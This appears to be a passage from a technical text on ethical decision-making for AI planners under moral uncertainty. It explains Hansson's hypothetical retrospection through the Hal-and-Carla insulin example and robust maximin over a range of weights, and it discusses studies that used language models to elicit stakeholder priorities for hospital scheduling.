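A designer can use a decision rule that doesn't need weights. The system in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* ranks moral theories and settles disagreements between theories of equal rank by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome, the system checks whether its decision would look like a mistake in hindsight.

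An outcome is objectionable under a moral theory if another plan could have led to something better by that theory and also looked better beforehand. For example, a company chooses between making a beauty product and researching a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, the outcome is objectionable because the company missed that chance. If it researches the drug and fails, the outcome is not objectionable, because research was still the better choice at the time. For each theory, the system finds the probability that a plan will lead to an objectionable outcome. It adds these probabilities to get the plan's score, then chooses the plan with the lowest score.

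The system finds every plan that no other plan dominates, then compares their scores. Its designers excluded random policies, partly because they doubt that randomness is acceptable in ethical decisions. They also warn that the plan with the lowest score may be missing from a convex coverage set, the kind that weighted sums produce. Sampling weights could therefore miss that plan.

Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simple version, a delivery will come in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so he dies before the delivery arrives with probability 0.84. If he steals, both survive with probability 0.6, exactly one dies with probability 0.3, and both die with probability 0.1, which gives an average of 0.5 deaths.

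Suppose a utilitarian theory and an absolute ban on stealing have equal rank, and each can count against an outcome only once. The utilitarian theory counts against every outcome in which Hal waits and dies, so waiting scores 0.84. The ban counts against every outcome of stealing, so stealing scores 1. Hal should wait because waiting has the lower score.

This verdict would be the same if each death counted a thousand times as much, because the score measures how often an objection arises under a theory, not how serious it is. The verdict also depends on how stakeholders list the theories. If they listed two versions of utilitarianism that agreed about this case, waiting would score 1.68 and the verdict would be that Hal should steal. The procedure needs no weights, but giving theories equal rank works much like giving them equal credence, and the verdict can likewise change when one theory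 is divided into several.

The designers' experiments used a longer version with twenty ten-minute steps, in which Hal might be caught or leave money for Carla. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the system chose stealing, with a score of 0.109. Adding the ban raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the choice. When the designers replaced the ban with a theory that allows stealing with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could and the score was 0.147. That run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so the lower score can't be attributed to compensation alone. When Carla's welfare outranked Hal's, he had to stay at home.

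Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The system compares outcomes from all of a policy's possible histories, and there can be exponentially many of them. Its designers recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Guarding against the worst weights

A designer who can narrow the weights down to a range might want a plan that does tolerably well throughout it. Robust optimisation applies maximin to the range, selecting the plan whose lowest total is highest. Suppose the hospital's staff agree only that the weight on speed is between 0.5 and 0.9:

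| Plan | Total at the middle weight, 0.7 | Lowest total in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 | 5 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 |
| Detour | 3 | 1 |

The robots would choose the direct plan using the middle weight and the mixed plan using the robust method. If they drew a weight uniformly at random from the range, they would follow the direct plan three times in four and the mixed plan otherwise.

Boresta and colleagues measured how often such disagreements occur in two healthcare problems, one for an outpatient clinic and one for an emergency department. For the clinic, they had language models act as intake staff, providers and schedulers and rate the importance of patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. They built a range of weights from these ratings. For the emergency department, they derived the range from the models' choices between pairs. The robust method and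 the average weights gave different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic, and different arrangements in 5 of 6 for the emergency department.

These counts are high, but they don't measure how much the choices differed in quality, and two different schedules can perform almost equally well. The counts also depend on the ranges. In the clinic study, discussion among the models sometimes erased the differences between their roles, while a simple average of the ratings preserved them. A range built after such a discussion could look reassuringly narrow only because the models had started to agree.

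The robust method protects against every weight inside the range, however improbable, but not against weights outside it. In the hospital example, the direct plan's lowest total is ten times the lower limit on w, so the choice depends on whether that limit is above 0.6. If further questions to staff narrowed the range to between 0.65 and 0.75, the direct plan's lowest total would rise to 6.5 and the robust method would select it too.
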